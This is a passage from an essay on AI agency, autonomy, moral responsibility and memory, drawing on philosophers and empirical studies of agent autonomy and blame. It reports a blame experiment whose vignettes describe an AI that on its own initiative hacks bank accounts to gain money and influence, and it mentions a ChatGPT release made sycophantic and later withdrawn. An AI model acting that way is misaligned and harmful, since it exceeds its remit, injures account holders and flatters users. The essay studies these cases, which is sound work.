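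The ratings changed for planning, acting and freedom from control, but not for sensing or having a goal. Sousa Silva and colleagues had expected the robot's questions to make it seem less goal-directed, and they suspect that the items on goals may be flawed. But someone who asks whether to buy apples or pears is still trying to do the shopping, so the participants may have been right that the questions did not make the robot less goal-directed. The questionnaire has no item on learning, so it does not directly measure autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense.

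### How long agents work without help

Freedom from supervision is the easiest kind of autonomy to measure, because a company can record how long its agents work before they stop or a person steps in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) did this for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest stretches grew much faster than the median. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise did not jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were also becoming more trusting or more ambitious.

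Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's coding agent worked for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote about 30,000 lines of code for a design tool. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found that typical users of the same agent hand over substantial blocks of work but do not keep it running around the clock. Among OpenAI's own staff, daily running time at the 99th percentile had risen by nearly 88% since 7 April 2026. Running time is the total for all of a person's agents, so four agents working for six hours each count as 24 hours, and part of the increase may come from people running more agents at once.

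Another common measure, easily confused with these running times, is the time a person would need for the same task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete without help 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. An agent might finish such a task in ten minutes. Anthropic cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people nearly five hours. Both figures measure what a model can do alone, whereas running time also depends on how much users let it do.

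Running time is an imperfect measure even of supervision, because a new model that does the same work in half the time will seem less autonomous. People can also supervise an agent without approving its actions. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5%. They seem to watch for problems instead of checking every step.

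On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, most often to offer a choice between approaches. Each question shortens the recorded stretch of work, which lowers this measure of autonomy. But knowing when to ask could just as well be a sign of autonomy in the Kantian sense, as it is in a junior doctor who calls a consultant before trying an unfamiliar procedure.

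### How people react to autonomy and to sentience

Stories about AI often combine autonomy with sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four experiments that tried to separate their effects. In three pilot studies, 374 people defined the two terms, ranked related capacities, and tested descriptions for the main experiments. They associated autonomy with free will, independence, self-control, making one's own choices and changing one's goals.

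In the main experiments, 2,702 US adults read about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion. The autonomous version could turn itself on at any time and acted completely independently. Once, when a breeze cooled the room, it turned itself on and dropped its calculations to read about wind. The version without autonomy stayed off until somebody turned it on. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze, while the version without sentience felt nothing. Participants then rated Corion's capacity to think and feel, and answered questions about AI in general, such as whether it deserves respect, whether it may harm people and whether to ban advanced forms of it.

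The first experiment, with 254 people, varied only autonomy, and the second, with 256, varied only sentience. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and an effect of 0.8 is large.

| Rating | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
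| AI deserves good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| AI may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

Describing Corion as autonomous or as sentient greatly increased how much of a mind people attributed to it, and the sentience description had the larger effect. Part of this difference arises because participants were asked whether Corion has feelings, and the sentience group had just read that it does. Less predictably, people who read only about Corion's feelings also rated it as much more autonomous (d = 1.64), and those who read only about its autonomy rated it as more sentient (d = 1.30).

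The last two experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, gave every participant information about both capacities. Sentience again had a much larger effect on mind perception. In the fourth experiment, it accounted for 49% of the variation in ratings once the effect of autonomy was set aside, and autonomy accounted for 11% on the same basis. Overall, sentience also increased moral consideration more than autonomy did, but the evidence for this is less consistent. In the first two experiments, which tested each capacity separately, autonomy had the larger effects. In the fourth, sentience was only slightly ahead, and each accounted for 2% of the variation or less. An AI with both capacities did not clearly get more moral consideration than an AI with one.

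Autonomy slightly increased perceived threat in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, where participants read nothing about Corion's autonomy. One explanation is that people assume an AI with feelings also acts independently, and worry about that independence rather than the feelings. Changes in AI news between the experiments may also have contributed.

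The experiments can't show which kind of autonomy people find threatening, because the autonomous Corion turns itself on, acts without supervision and changes its own goals. A version that turned itself on but always went back to its assigned calculations might have worried people much less.

### Hooker's two explanations

These scales and experiments all treat autonomy as a matter of degree. For Hooker, autonomy separates agents from everything else. Behaviour is an action if it can be explained both by its physical causes, such as brain chemistry or an algorithm, and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation, since nobody can reasonably suppose that the mosquito thought about its hunger and decided to bite. A hiccup isn't an action either. But if I hold my breath to stop the hiccups, that is an action, because my brain causes it and I also do it for a reason,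 which is that people have told me it works.

Hooker applies this to a household robot that has not washed the dishes. When its owner asks why, the robot replies that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic told it to avoid water until the joints have a protective coating. If the owner can routinely have such conversations with the robot, it is reasonable to regard it as an agent. The robot doesn't need emotions. It also doesn't need a reason for every arm movement, since people act out of habit too when they drive or brush their teeth. It can be an agent even if the owner knows the program well enough to predict everything it will do. Hooker contrasts this with a view attributed to Dennett, that we see free choice where behaviour is too complex to explain in any other way.

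Like Anscombe and Davidson, Hooker ties action to reasons, but does not require the reasons to be the causes. This avoids the puzzle of the climber whose desire makes his hands slip, but makes it harder to tell a genuine reason from one that is merely plausible. Language models can readily produce explanations of what they have done. Suppose the robot avoids the sink because of a navigation fault, and mentions rust only because it sounds plausible. The conversation would be the same as if rust were the real reason. The owner could test the explanation by having the robot's joints coated. If the robot then washes the dishes, the rust explains its behaviour, and if it keeps avoiding them, the rust probably does not. Hooker's requirement that the explanation be reasonable allows for such tests.

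Hooker's other main claim, that all actions are ethical, is much harder to accept. Hooker argues that a reason for one person is a reason for anyone in the same position, so someone who lies because it is convenient is endorsing a policy of lying whenever it is convenient. If everyone followed that policy, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would stop working. Hooker concludes that the liar's reasons are incoherent and can't explain the lie, which makes it mere behaviour and not an action. On this view, a truly autonomous machine would be ethical. But Anscombe's man at the pump, who poisons a household because he wants the people inside dead, is one of the clearest examples of intentional action in the literature. An account on which he is not acting is no longer an account of action. One can accept that agents act for reasons without accepting that immoral reasons can't explain what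 they do.

### Borrowed goals

Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) argue in *Critique of Agent Model* that genuine agency requires internal structures for goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning, so the household robot would need more than good answers to qualify. Today's AI agents get much of this from scaffolding, the software that engineers build around a model. People write the instructions that define the system's purpose and role, and a workflow they designed may determine when it plans, checks its work or stops. Xing and colleagues call such systems "agentic" and reserve "agentive" for those whose abilities arise from within.

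They also propose a design for an agentive system. It would break its goals into smaller ones, develop its identity over time, try out actions in a separately trained model of the world and learn to regulate itself. Downes (2026) quotes their requirement that learning be "continuous and endogenous", meaning that the system would keep changing its own parameters as it gained real and simulated experience.

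According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), the same language model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on how its scaffolding, the software around it, stores its memories, directs it to tools and decides when to stop or try again. Some of what looks like the model's competence therefore comes from the scaffolding. But this argument is about the model, and a user deals with the model and the scaffolding together. If the boundary of the system includes both, as Abel and colleagues' work on frames of reference would allow, the goals and stopping rules are inside it. Xing and colleagues need a reason for drawing the boundary around the model alone.

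Gardner and Baulin (2025) make a similar distinction in *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework*, but with a different requirement. They contrast "agentic" AI, which is often only semi-autonomous, with "agential" systems, which are fully autonomous and produce themselves. So far only living things are agential. A factory-built robot would not be agential even if it had everything on Xing and colleagues' list.

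An AI agent's goals aren't disqualified just because they came from others. Chai and Railton note that people, too, acquire most of their goals through social learning. A woman may have become a doctor because her parents kept talking about it, but she is still acting as an agent when she treats a patient.

A defender of Xing and colleagues could answer that the doctor can change her mind. Chai and Railton themselves contrast people, who revise their ultimate goals, with current AI systems, which mostly work out plans and sub-goals for ends that someone else specified. The doctor might decide at forty that she would rather be a carpenter. But the standards by which she judges her career also came from somewhere, perhaps friends, books or an inherited temperament. If an outside origin disqualified her first goal, it would also disqualify the second.

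A better answer is that her parents' control has ended. They can't give her a new ambition by rewriting a paragraph, whereas a passenger can change a driverless taxi's destination at any moment. Developers can also change how a system treats everyone who uses it. Chai and Railton mention a change to ChatGPT, apparently meant to make it more agreeable, that made it sycophantic. OpenAI then withdrew that release. This difference between most people and most current AI agents lies in who controls their goals now, not where the goals came from.

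This is a difference in autonomy, though, and the call-centre clerk seems to be an agent without having much autonomy. "Because my supervisor told me to" is an ordinary answer to Anscombe's question "Why?" An AI agent that could give this kind of answer, and whose behaviour confirmed it, could be an agent on Hooker's account and still fail Xing and colleagues' test.

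## Responsibility and moral agency

A clerk who says "Because my supervisor told me to" explains why she acted, but she may still be to blame. Writers disagree about how agency and responsibility are connected. Responsibility could be part of agency, so that nothing is an agent unless people can hold it responsible. It could require a richer kind of agency. Or it could be a separate matter that depends on how people blame, punish and compensate one another.

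*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) gives the example of a bear that steals food from campers. Like the dog that runs into the road, the bear acts but doesn't deserve blame. Such cases count against defining agency to include responsibility.

As Dai explains, List and Pettit think an agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets three further conditions. It must face a choice between good and bad or right and wrong, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. The bear is an agent but fails the second condition. A prisoner who sees a guard beating someone beyond a locked door is also an agent, but she fails the third because she knows the beating is wrong and can't stop it.

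Some responsibility depends on social arrangements. For example, the law can require an employer to compensate a customer whom an employee injured, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This kind of responsibility is called liability. Blame normally requires that the person did something she shouldn't have or failed to do something she should have. Much of the argument about machines concerns blame, but the practical worry is often about liability.

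### Floridi and Sanders on morality without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) separate moral agency from responsibility so that they can discuss the good and evil that software causes without first settling whether software has a mind. They call this approach "mind-less morality".

Their method starts with a level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. The user of an email filter might consider the messages that arrive, the folders they end up in and the corrections she makes. Its programmer might also include every line of the code.

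The observer then tests the system, at the chosen level, against their three criteria for an agent, which they define in terms of changes of state:

- The system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, as the filter does when it files a new message.
- It is autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, as when the filter tidies old messages overnight.
- It is adaptable if it can change its transition rules, which determine how one state leads to the next. The filter does this if it starts treating a shop's newsletters as junk after a few corrections.

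At the user's level of abstraction, the filter passes all three tests, so it is an agent. But the programmer can see the learning procedure and may find a single fixed rule that covers both the sorting and the learning. At that level the filter isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept that agency depends on the level of abstraction, much as Abel and colleagues later argued that it depends on a frame of reference.

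An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. Floridi and Sanders describe morality as a threshold on the features the observer has chosen. For an automatic insulin pump, the threshold might be a maximum dose per hour. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it. By this standard, one overdose in ten years would make the pump evil, so calling it evil means only that it violated the threshold and is not a judgment of its character.

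The last step separates accountability from responsibility. For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is morally accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome. To be morally responsible, it must also have the right intentional states, such as meaning to cause the harm. The pump could be accountable for an overdose without being responsible for it. In ordinary English, by contrast, "accountable" means having to answer to other people. The framework also allows animals and organisations to be moral agents, whether or not they have free will or emotions.

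Véliz (2021) objects in *Moral zombies* that tornadoes also operate without human help, and nobody thinks this makes them agents. The comparison works against a definition of agency based on autonomy alone, but Floridi and Sanders can reply that a tornado doesn't change its own transition rules, at least at any level of abstraction people normally use for weather.

Véliz also rejects the separation of accountability from responsibility. Floridi and Sanders say that people who combine the two confuse identifying a moral agent with evaluating it. Véliz answers that morality is evaluative from the start, so calling someone a moral agent already implies that she is open to praise or blame. This part of the dispute is largely about a word. Neither side thinks the insulin pump deserves blame, and both could agree that it caused the overdose. Floridi and Sanders have a useful category for systems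 that cause harm and may learn to behave differently. But most writers use "moral agent" for someone who can be responsible, so applying the term to the pump is likely to cause misunderstanding.

### Whether a moral agent must have feelings

Véliz's main argument concerns the richer kind of moral agent, one that can deserve blame. It uses an imaginary creature, the moral zombie, which behaves exactly as a person does but feels nothing. The zombie feels no joy when it gives to charity and no guilt when it insults people. According to Véliz, responsible agents must be able to act for moral reasons, which requires understanding what makes an action good or bad. To understand what it means to hurt someone, an agent must know from experience what pain is like. Véliz concludes that moral zombies and algorithms can't be moral agents because they have no experiences.

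The argument doesn't require experience of every kind of pain. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what other pains are like. But if a zombie is standing on your foot and moves when you say it hurts, Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the reason you gave.

Véliz adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, because people can only program it. This distinguishes people from machines less clearly now that users routinely change what a language model does by explaining in plain English why they want something else. Véliz could reply that the reasons still don't matter to the model, but then the argument depends on whether the model can feel, and the claim about persuasion adds no separate support.

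In reply, Semler (2025) keeps the demanding standard that Floridi and Sanders drop, which requires moral agents to be able to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what they do. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* considers four abilities in turn and argues that a robot without consciousness could in principle meet this standard.

The first is action. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and this belief leads her to take her passport to Zurich, but having the belief doesn't feel like anything. Semler thinks desires and intentions can also lead to action without any accompanying feeling.

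The second ability is having moral concepts, including the concept of pain. Semler compares the concept of pain to the concept of red, which a blind person can have without ever having seen anything red. Likewise, a being that had never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes people's behaviour.

The third is responding to moral reasons. Suppose Aleks can take a short path home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. He has to notice that the short path would injure someone, treat that as a reason against taking it, and change his route because of it. People's feelings often help them do these things, but Semler argues that other sources of information could help in the same way.

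The fourth is moral understanding, which Semler describes as a set of abilities. They include following someone's explanation of why an action is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. These all seem to be forms of reasoning.

Véliz and Semler also disagree about psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but show little guilt or sympathy. Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion is not enough for moral agency. Semler suggests that they may understand morality but not act on it, which would make them bad moral agents.

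The main question is whether second-hand knowledge of suffering is enough for responsibility. A surgeon born unable to feel physical pain can still know that her patients feel it, and give them an anaesthetic for that reason. If she once left it out to save time, people would blame her, and never having felt a cut would be no excuse. This suggests that a person can be responsible for a kind of harm she has never felt. The surgeon has presumably felt grief and disappointment, so she isn't a complete counterexample to Véliz, but Véliz needs a further argument to show that some first-hand suffering is still necessary.

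Véliz also argues on practical grounds that locking a robot in a cell would be mere theatre, and that blaming it could let the people who built it escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about calling machines moral agents, but it doesn't show that they can't be. Blaming one party also doesn't have to reduce another's blame. If a manager orders a fraud and an accountant carries it out, both are responsible.

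### Agents that nobody could wrong

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Most people think that babies and many animals are moral patients without being moral agents. Formosa and colleagues note that Floridi and Sanders called the reverse case, a moral agent that is not a moral patient, "utterly unrealistic", because nothing could affect such an agent.

Formosa and colleagues argue that AI could provide such a case. They use the philosopher James Moor's four levels of ethical agent, which they illustrate with toasters. The lowest-level toaster merely has ethical effects, because it can burn someone. A second-level toaster has a light that its designers added to warn people when it is hot. A third-level toaster would turn on the light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people. A fourth-level toaster would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

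A toaster could not be much of a moral agent, because it can only make toast and turn on a light. But Formosa and colleagues think that a future system without consciousness might reach the third level across a wide range of situations, perhaps by combining ethical rules with learned behaviour, and so have a limited form of moral agency. If only conscious beings can be moral patients, because only they can experience their interests being met or frustrated, nobody could wrong this system. Even switching it off would not wrong it, though that might be wasteful or inconvenient.

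Both premises are open to challenge. Véliz holds that Moor's third and fourth levels are the same, since a system that feels nothing can't adequately identify and respond to ethical problems. Formosa and colleagues acknowledge that their account of moral patients has difficulty with ecosystems, which some people think we can wrong even though they have no experiences. Formosa and colleagues present the separation as a possibility worth taking seriously, and deny that current AI systems have even the basic agency of a bacterium.

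The disagreement with Floridi and Sanders depends partly on how "moral patient" is defined. They describe moral patients as things that others can act upon for good or evil, so an unconscious robot would be a patient if damaging it counted as evil. Under Formosa and colleagues' narrower definition, the damage would also have to matter to the robot from its own point of view.

### Makers' intentions and the responsibility gap

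If a machine isn't responsible for the harm it causes, the obvious alternative is to hold the people behind it responsible. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues in *Computer Systems* (2011) that computers are moral entities but not, on their own, moral agents. In her view, a moral agent must intend to act, and this intention comes from a freedom that computers lack. But computers differ from rocks because people design them for a purpose and choose to use them. If a landlord uses a program to screen tenants' applications, the designer's intentions, the program's behaviour and the landlord's intentions all contribute to a rejection, and Johnson would have us evaluate them together.

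In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) also focuses on the designers. A machine may choose its actions, but its designers determine in advance the beliefs and desires behind its choices. Courtenage argues that this excuses the machine from moral responsibility.

Both arguments are harder to apply when the program learns. The screening program might learn from past tenants that people who phone at night tend to pay late, and start rejecting nurses who work night shifts, without the designer intending this or the landlord knowing about it. Johnson could reply that the designer intended the program to look for patterns and the landlord intended to act on them. That seems right, but it doesn't show that either could have foreseen or prevented this particular harm.

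The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* entry reports Matthias's argument that such cases create a growing "responsibility gap". As technology becomes more complex and people have less direct control over it, more harms occur for which nobody seems to be responsible. The machine doesn't qualify for blame, and the people involved lacked the knowledge or control that would make blaming them fair. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) responds to Floridi and Sanders by asking whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

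The gap in blame is probably smaller than it looks. The designer couldn't have predicted the rule about night calls, but could have predicted that a program searching for patterns would sometimes find unfair ones. The designer could have tested for them before selling the program, and the landlord could have checked some of the rejections. If neither did, they are responsible for their carelessness, even though they didn't foresee what would happen to the nurses. A gap remains if everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway. The law could still make someone liable, as it does in many places when a dog with no history of biting injures a visitor.

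Chan and colleagues take a similar view of AI systems with a high degree of agency, insisting that attributing agency to a system "in no way shifts moral responsibility" from people to the system. People can be responsible for those who act on their behalf, as when a company is held responsible for negligently hiring an employee who then hurts someone. Chan and colleagues also want people to look beyond individual developers to the economic incentives and company cultures that push developers to release systems quickly.

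Critics worry that calling AI an agent hides the people who design it and the often exploited workers who help to make it. Chan and colleagues share this concern but defend the term, because people who assume that AI can't have agency may fail to notice when they are handing over decisions to it. Their reply is convincing, because their definition of agency doesn't mention responsibility, but it leaves open how much responsibility each person has. Someone who approves every step an AI system takes has more control than someone who gives it a broad goal and leaves it unattended, and control is one of List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility.

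Dai argues that AI is not a moral agent on either of two common views of agency. The mechanistic view, for which Dai uses List and Pettit's account, defines agency by a system's ability to process information and act on it. A language model might meet that definition, and perhaps even the condition that a moral agent can judge right and wrong. But Dai argued in 2024 that it lacks control over most of the harms that matter, since it can write that one option is better than another without being able to carry out either. It controls the text it produces, but that would make it responsible only for individual pieces of text, not for wider patterns of harm. There also seems to be no way to penalise it except by changing it.

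AI agents with tools weaken the first objection, since an agent that can send emails and delete files can often carry out the option it prefers. The objection about penalties still applies, but it concerns what people can do after the harm. A man who confesses to murder on his deathbed still deserves blame, even though it is too late to punish him.

The volitional view comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. On this view, agents have purposes of their own, things matter to them, and they can ask what kind of person a choice would make them. A woman might refuse to run away because she wants to be brave, even though running would be safer. A computer that calculates a payroll has only a derivative purpose, which it gets from its users. If someone ran the same program to calculate digits of pi, that would be what the computer was doing. Dai concludes that on this view AI isn't an agent in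 the morally relevant sense.

Dai therefore recommends judging AI as the outcome of a political process. People could ask who chose a chatbot's values, how they settled disagreements and whether those affected had a say. People could also judge a chatbot by the standards of a particular job. For a chatbot that offers therapy, this would mean asking whether it is a good therapist rather than a good person. Both approaches can give useful answers even if philosophers never agree on whether the chatbot is an agent.

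### How people rate and blame AI systems

People connect agency with responsibility but distinguish between them. The 2007 survey couldn't separate the two cleanly because its Agency factor included morality, but later researchers have measured them more separately. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* page describes a ten-item questionnaire from 2019 with separate dimensions for a machine's morality and its dependency on programming or human control. A respondent could indicate that a robot knows right from wrong but does only what its makers programmed it to do.

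In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, 975 US adults each rated 13 things, from a set of 26 that included 14 AI systems, on scales from 0 to 100. The moral agency score was the average of two ratings, which measured how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

| Rating | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
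|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4.01 (rock) | 21.85 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39.42 (Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy) | 93.72 |
| Moral agency | 9.33 (plate) | 23.20 (Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner) | 54.58 (Tesla Full Self-Driving car) | 94.28 |

Every AI system scored well below a corporation on moral agency. The Tesla was about level with a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT with a cat.

Participants distinguished moral agency from agency, and the AI systems came in a different order on each. Cicero came first for agency, but only Roomba and the game-playing program AlphaZero scored lower on moral agency. The researchers suggest that people were thinking about possible harm. A self-driving car can kill someone, while Cicero can at worst betray an opponent in a game.

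Among the AI systems, a 10-point increase in perceived agency was associated with a 2.8-point increase in moral agency, and a 10-point increase in perceived experience (the capacity to feel) with a 2.6-point increase. Together, perceived agency and experience explained only 11% of the variation in moral agency. By the same calculation, an AI system that a participant rated at zero for both would score about 32 for moral agency, over three times the score of a plate.

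The wording may have raised these scores. Someone could say it would be very wrong for a car to run over a pedestrian, yet not think the car was to blame. Participants may also have had the car's owner or manufacturer in mind, although the researchers' further analysis suggested this was unlikely to explain the results.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) studied how 162 people reacted to apologies from chatbots. People normally accept responsibility when they apologize, but the participants attributed little responsibility to the chatbots, rating it at 2.53 on average, compared with 3.77 for agency.

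Both ratings used seven-point scales, but the difference of 1.24 points is hard to interpret because the questions differed. The agency scale adapted the seven capacities from the 2007 survey. A participant could give chatbots a fairly high score for remembering, communicating and planning without thinking that they choose what to do. On the responsibility scale, participants rated how far chatbots have control over, and responsibility for, their decisions, actions and the consequences, so it also measured something close to autonomy. The scales overlapped too, since one of the agency items was about telling right from wrong. The averages don't show whether the people who saw more agency in chatbots also saw more responsibility.

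When participants explained their answers, about 39% said that chatbots are only programs and can't act for themselves, and 31% said that the people who create or use them are responsible. Another 30% described chatbots as machines without consciousness or emotions. One participant would not hold AI responsible until someone proved it sentient, which is close to Véliz's position. The first two explanations are closer to Johnson's.

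The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* varied how much an AI system decided for itself. In all versions of the story, the AI hacked bank accounts to get money. In the first, the user told it to make money by hacking. In the second, the user only told it to make money, and the AI chose to hack. In the third, the AI decided that money would give it more influence and hacked the accounts on its own initiative. Between 50 and 60 people read each version and rated blame from 0 to 100.

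| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the means | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the means | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Blame for the AI rose by 26 points when it chose the means, then stayed almost the same when it also chose the goal. Ratings of how far the AI caused the loss followed the same pattern, with no significant difference between the second and third versions. This suggests that people mainly care who decided to break the law. Once the AI has made that decision, more autonomy adds little, even with a worrying motive.

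The second user would deserve less blame than the first even if a human assistant had done the hacking, because the first asked for a crime and the second asked for money. The fall in blame for the user therefore does not have to involve the shift of responsibility that Chan and colleagues reject.

Another of the experiments gives better evidence of such a shift. Participants read the story in which the user only asks for money, but this time the AI consisted of two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's actions were the same, but the average blame they received fell from 50 to 28. Participants didn't have to divide a fixed amount of blame, so they could have given everyone high ratings. Describing the AI in more detail seems to have made the user look less responsible.

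Another version added the AI's developer, a company that had either ignored safety tests showing that the system could attack banks or never run the tests. Participants saw the company as a major cause in both cases. Including it lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had only asked for money, but barely changed their ratings of the AI. These judgements left no responsibility gap, since participants found both the company and the AI at fault. That doesn't settle Matthias's question, however, because a company that ignores or skips safety tests could have foreseen trouble.

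The experimenters also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. A person who followed an order to hack got 87 points of blame, compared with 47 for an AI that followed the same order. When the order was only to make money and the hacker chose the method, the person got 94 and the AI 74. Being ordered to hack seems to excuse an AI much more than a person. One explanation is that people think a human could have refused.

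## Memory and persistence over time

A driver who hits her head in a crash may forget the whole journey, but she still drove the car. Forgetting an action afterwards doesn't undo it. So if agency requires memory, it must be because agents need memory while they are acting.

Accounts of agency use "memory" for at least three abilities. Someone baking a cake needs all of them:

- She keeps track of the present state of the world, such as whether she has already added the salt. Without this ability she could respond only to what she senses at that moment, and might add salt every time she looked at the bowl.
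- She recalls past events, such as the day the cake burned. Without this ability she could still be a skilled baker, but she couldn't tell anyone what went wrong last time.
- She keeps plans and commitments, such as taking the cake to her sister at six. Without this ability she couldn't carry out anything she had to put aside and come back to, and nobody could rely on her promises.

A person can have one of these abilities without another. A man who promised to phone at six may forget to call, yet remember the promise at nine. His prospective memory failed, which is the ability to carry out a delayed intention at the right time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) cites research linking such lapses in the cockpit to a substantial share of major airline accidents. The 2007 survey referred only to "remembering things", so memory's high loading on the Agency factor doesn't show which of these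 abilities people had in mind.

### Plans that bind later conduct

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. One reason is that deliberation takes time, and they may not have enough of it when they need to act. People also need to coordinate their own activities and to coordinate with others.

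Bratman's example is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it leaves open how he will get to the airport, which gives him a problem to solve. His other plans rule out some solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then, so he only has to choose between a taxi and a bus.

Plans are useful in this way only if people mostly stick to them. A woman who has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert might find at the door that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she thought it all through again, she might choose the concert. But that would take time, and she may have arranged to meet a friend nearby after the play. If the time and trouble of reconsidering would outweigh what she would gain by switching, she does better to buy the ticket. People rarely calculate this and instead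 rely on habits of reconsidering or not, which Bratman counts as reasonable if they serve the person well enough in the long run. A past decision can therefore make it reasonable for her to do something she would not choose if she were starting afresh. Davidson, by contrast, had compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best, which a person has no general reason to act on if it turns out to be wrong.

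On Bratman's account, forming an intention ends deliberation about what to do and starts reasoning about how to do it. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) challenges this sequence by comparing it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent makes choices, observes their outcomes, and may have no clear point at which it stops evaluating its ends. This is a fair objection to a strict sequence of stages, but the theatregoer would still lose time and risk missing her friend if she kept reopening her decision.

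In *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, Hinchman (2017) agrees that intentions are stable but looks beyond their usefulness for a deeper explanation in how people constitute themselves over time. Hinchman also argues that an addict who doesn't want to be addicted can have stable intentions, such as a firm plan to buy drugs on Friday. If so, a person can keep a plan without wholeheartedly supporting it.

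Bratman (2017) claims in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that almost all of our intentional activity is part of some longer planned activity. This claim is about people, who have limited time and a strong need to coordinate, and it doesn't make planning a condition of all agency. A cat stalking a bird is acting, even though it has no long-term plans.

### Bent's rule and two hard cases

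Franklin and Graesser require that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. An agent can meet this requirement without planning or even storing information, because the effect can last in the environment. When a thermostat turns on the heat, for example, the room warms and the thermostat later senses the higher temperature.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats persistence as one of four properties of agentic systems. A persistent system accumulates state and experience that influence what it does later. Bent makes retained state a strict requirement, so a system that keeps no representation of its environment between interactions is not an agent. Under this rule, a robot vacuum cleaner that stores a map of the house and the location of its charger can qualify. A simpler one that turns whenever it bumps into something would not, even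 if it cleaned the floor equally well.

The simpler vacuum cleaner resembles the reactive robots that Rodney Brooks championed in the 1980s. Lassiter and Bent (2026) explain in *Defining AI Agents* that a reactive system has rules that link conditions directly to actions, and no internal representation of its surroundings. It can cope only with situations its designers considered in advance. Franklin and Graesser nevertheless count Brooks's robot Herbert as an agent. They even count each layer of its control system as an agent, because each layer senses and acts to do its own task.

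Lassiter and Bent themselves describe reactive systems as one of three common kinds of agent, which is hard to reconcile with Bent's rule. The rule could still be useful for its intended purpose of deciding what software to call an agent. But anyone who thinks a bacterium is an agent has little reason to exclude a robot just because it stores nothing.

KC, a patient with severe amnesia, lost the ability to recall any event from his own life after a motorcycle accident in 1981. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day, KC didn't know and described his state of mind as "blank". Another patient, HM, answered the same question with "whatever is beneficial". *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* relates this anecdote along with a researcher's impression that HM had no store of plans to consult. People often describe such patients as "stuck in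 time", and *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* takes up this view.

Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) disagree in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*. KC understood that he could change the future but not the past. When researchers offered him choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one up to ten years later, he chose much as other people his age did, waiting only if the later reward was big enough. On a personality questionnaire, he scored in the lowest percentile on living for present pleasure.

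KC therefore acts for reasons, including reasons about a future he can't picture. His case is strong evidence that agency doesn't require recalling past events, but he still has other kinds of memory. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that his short-term and working memory are intact, and that he remembers most of the facts he learned before the accident.

Whether KC satisfies Bent's rule depends on what counts as an interaction. If an interaction is one exchange in a conversation, he passes, since he could repeat Tulving's question when asked. If it is a whole visit, he may fail, because he remembers little of what has happened to him since the accident. He is clearly an agent, so the rule is plausible for people only if an interaction is a single exchange.

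### How AI agents store and retrieve information

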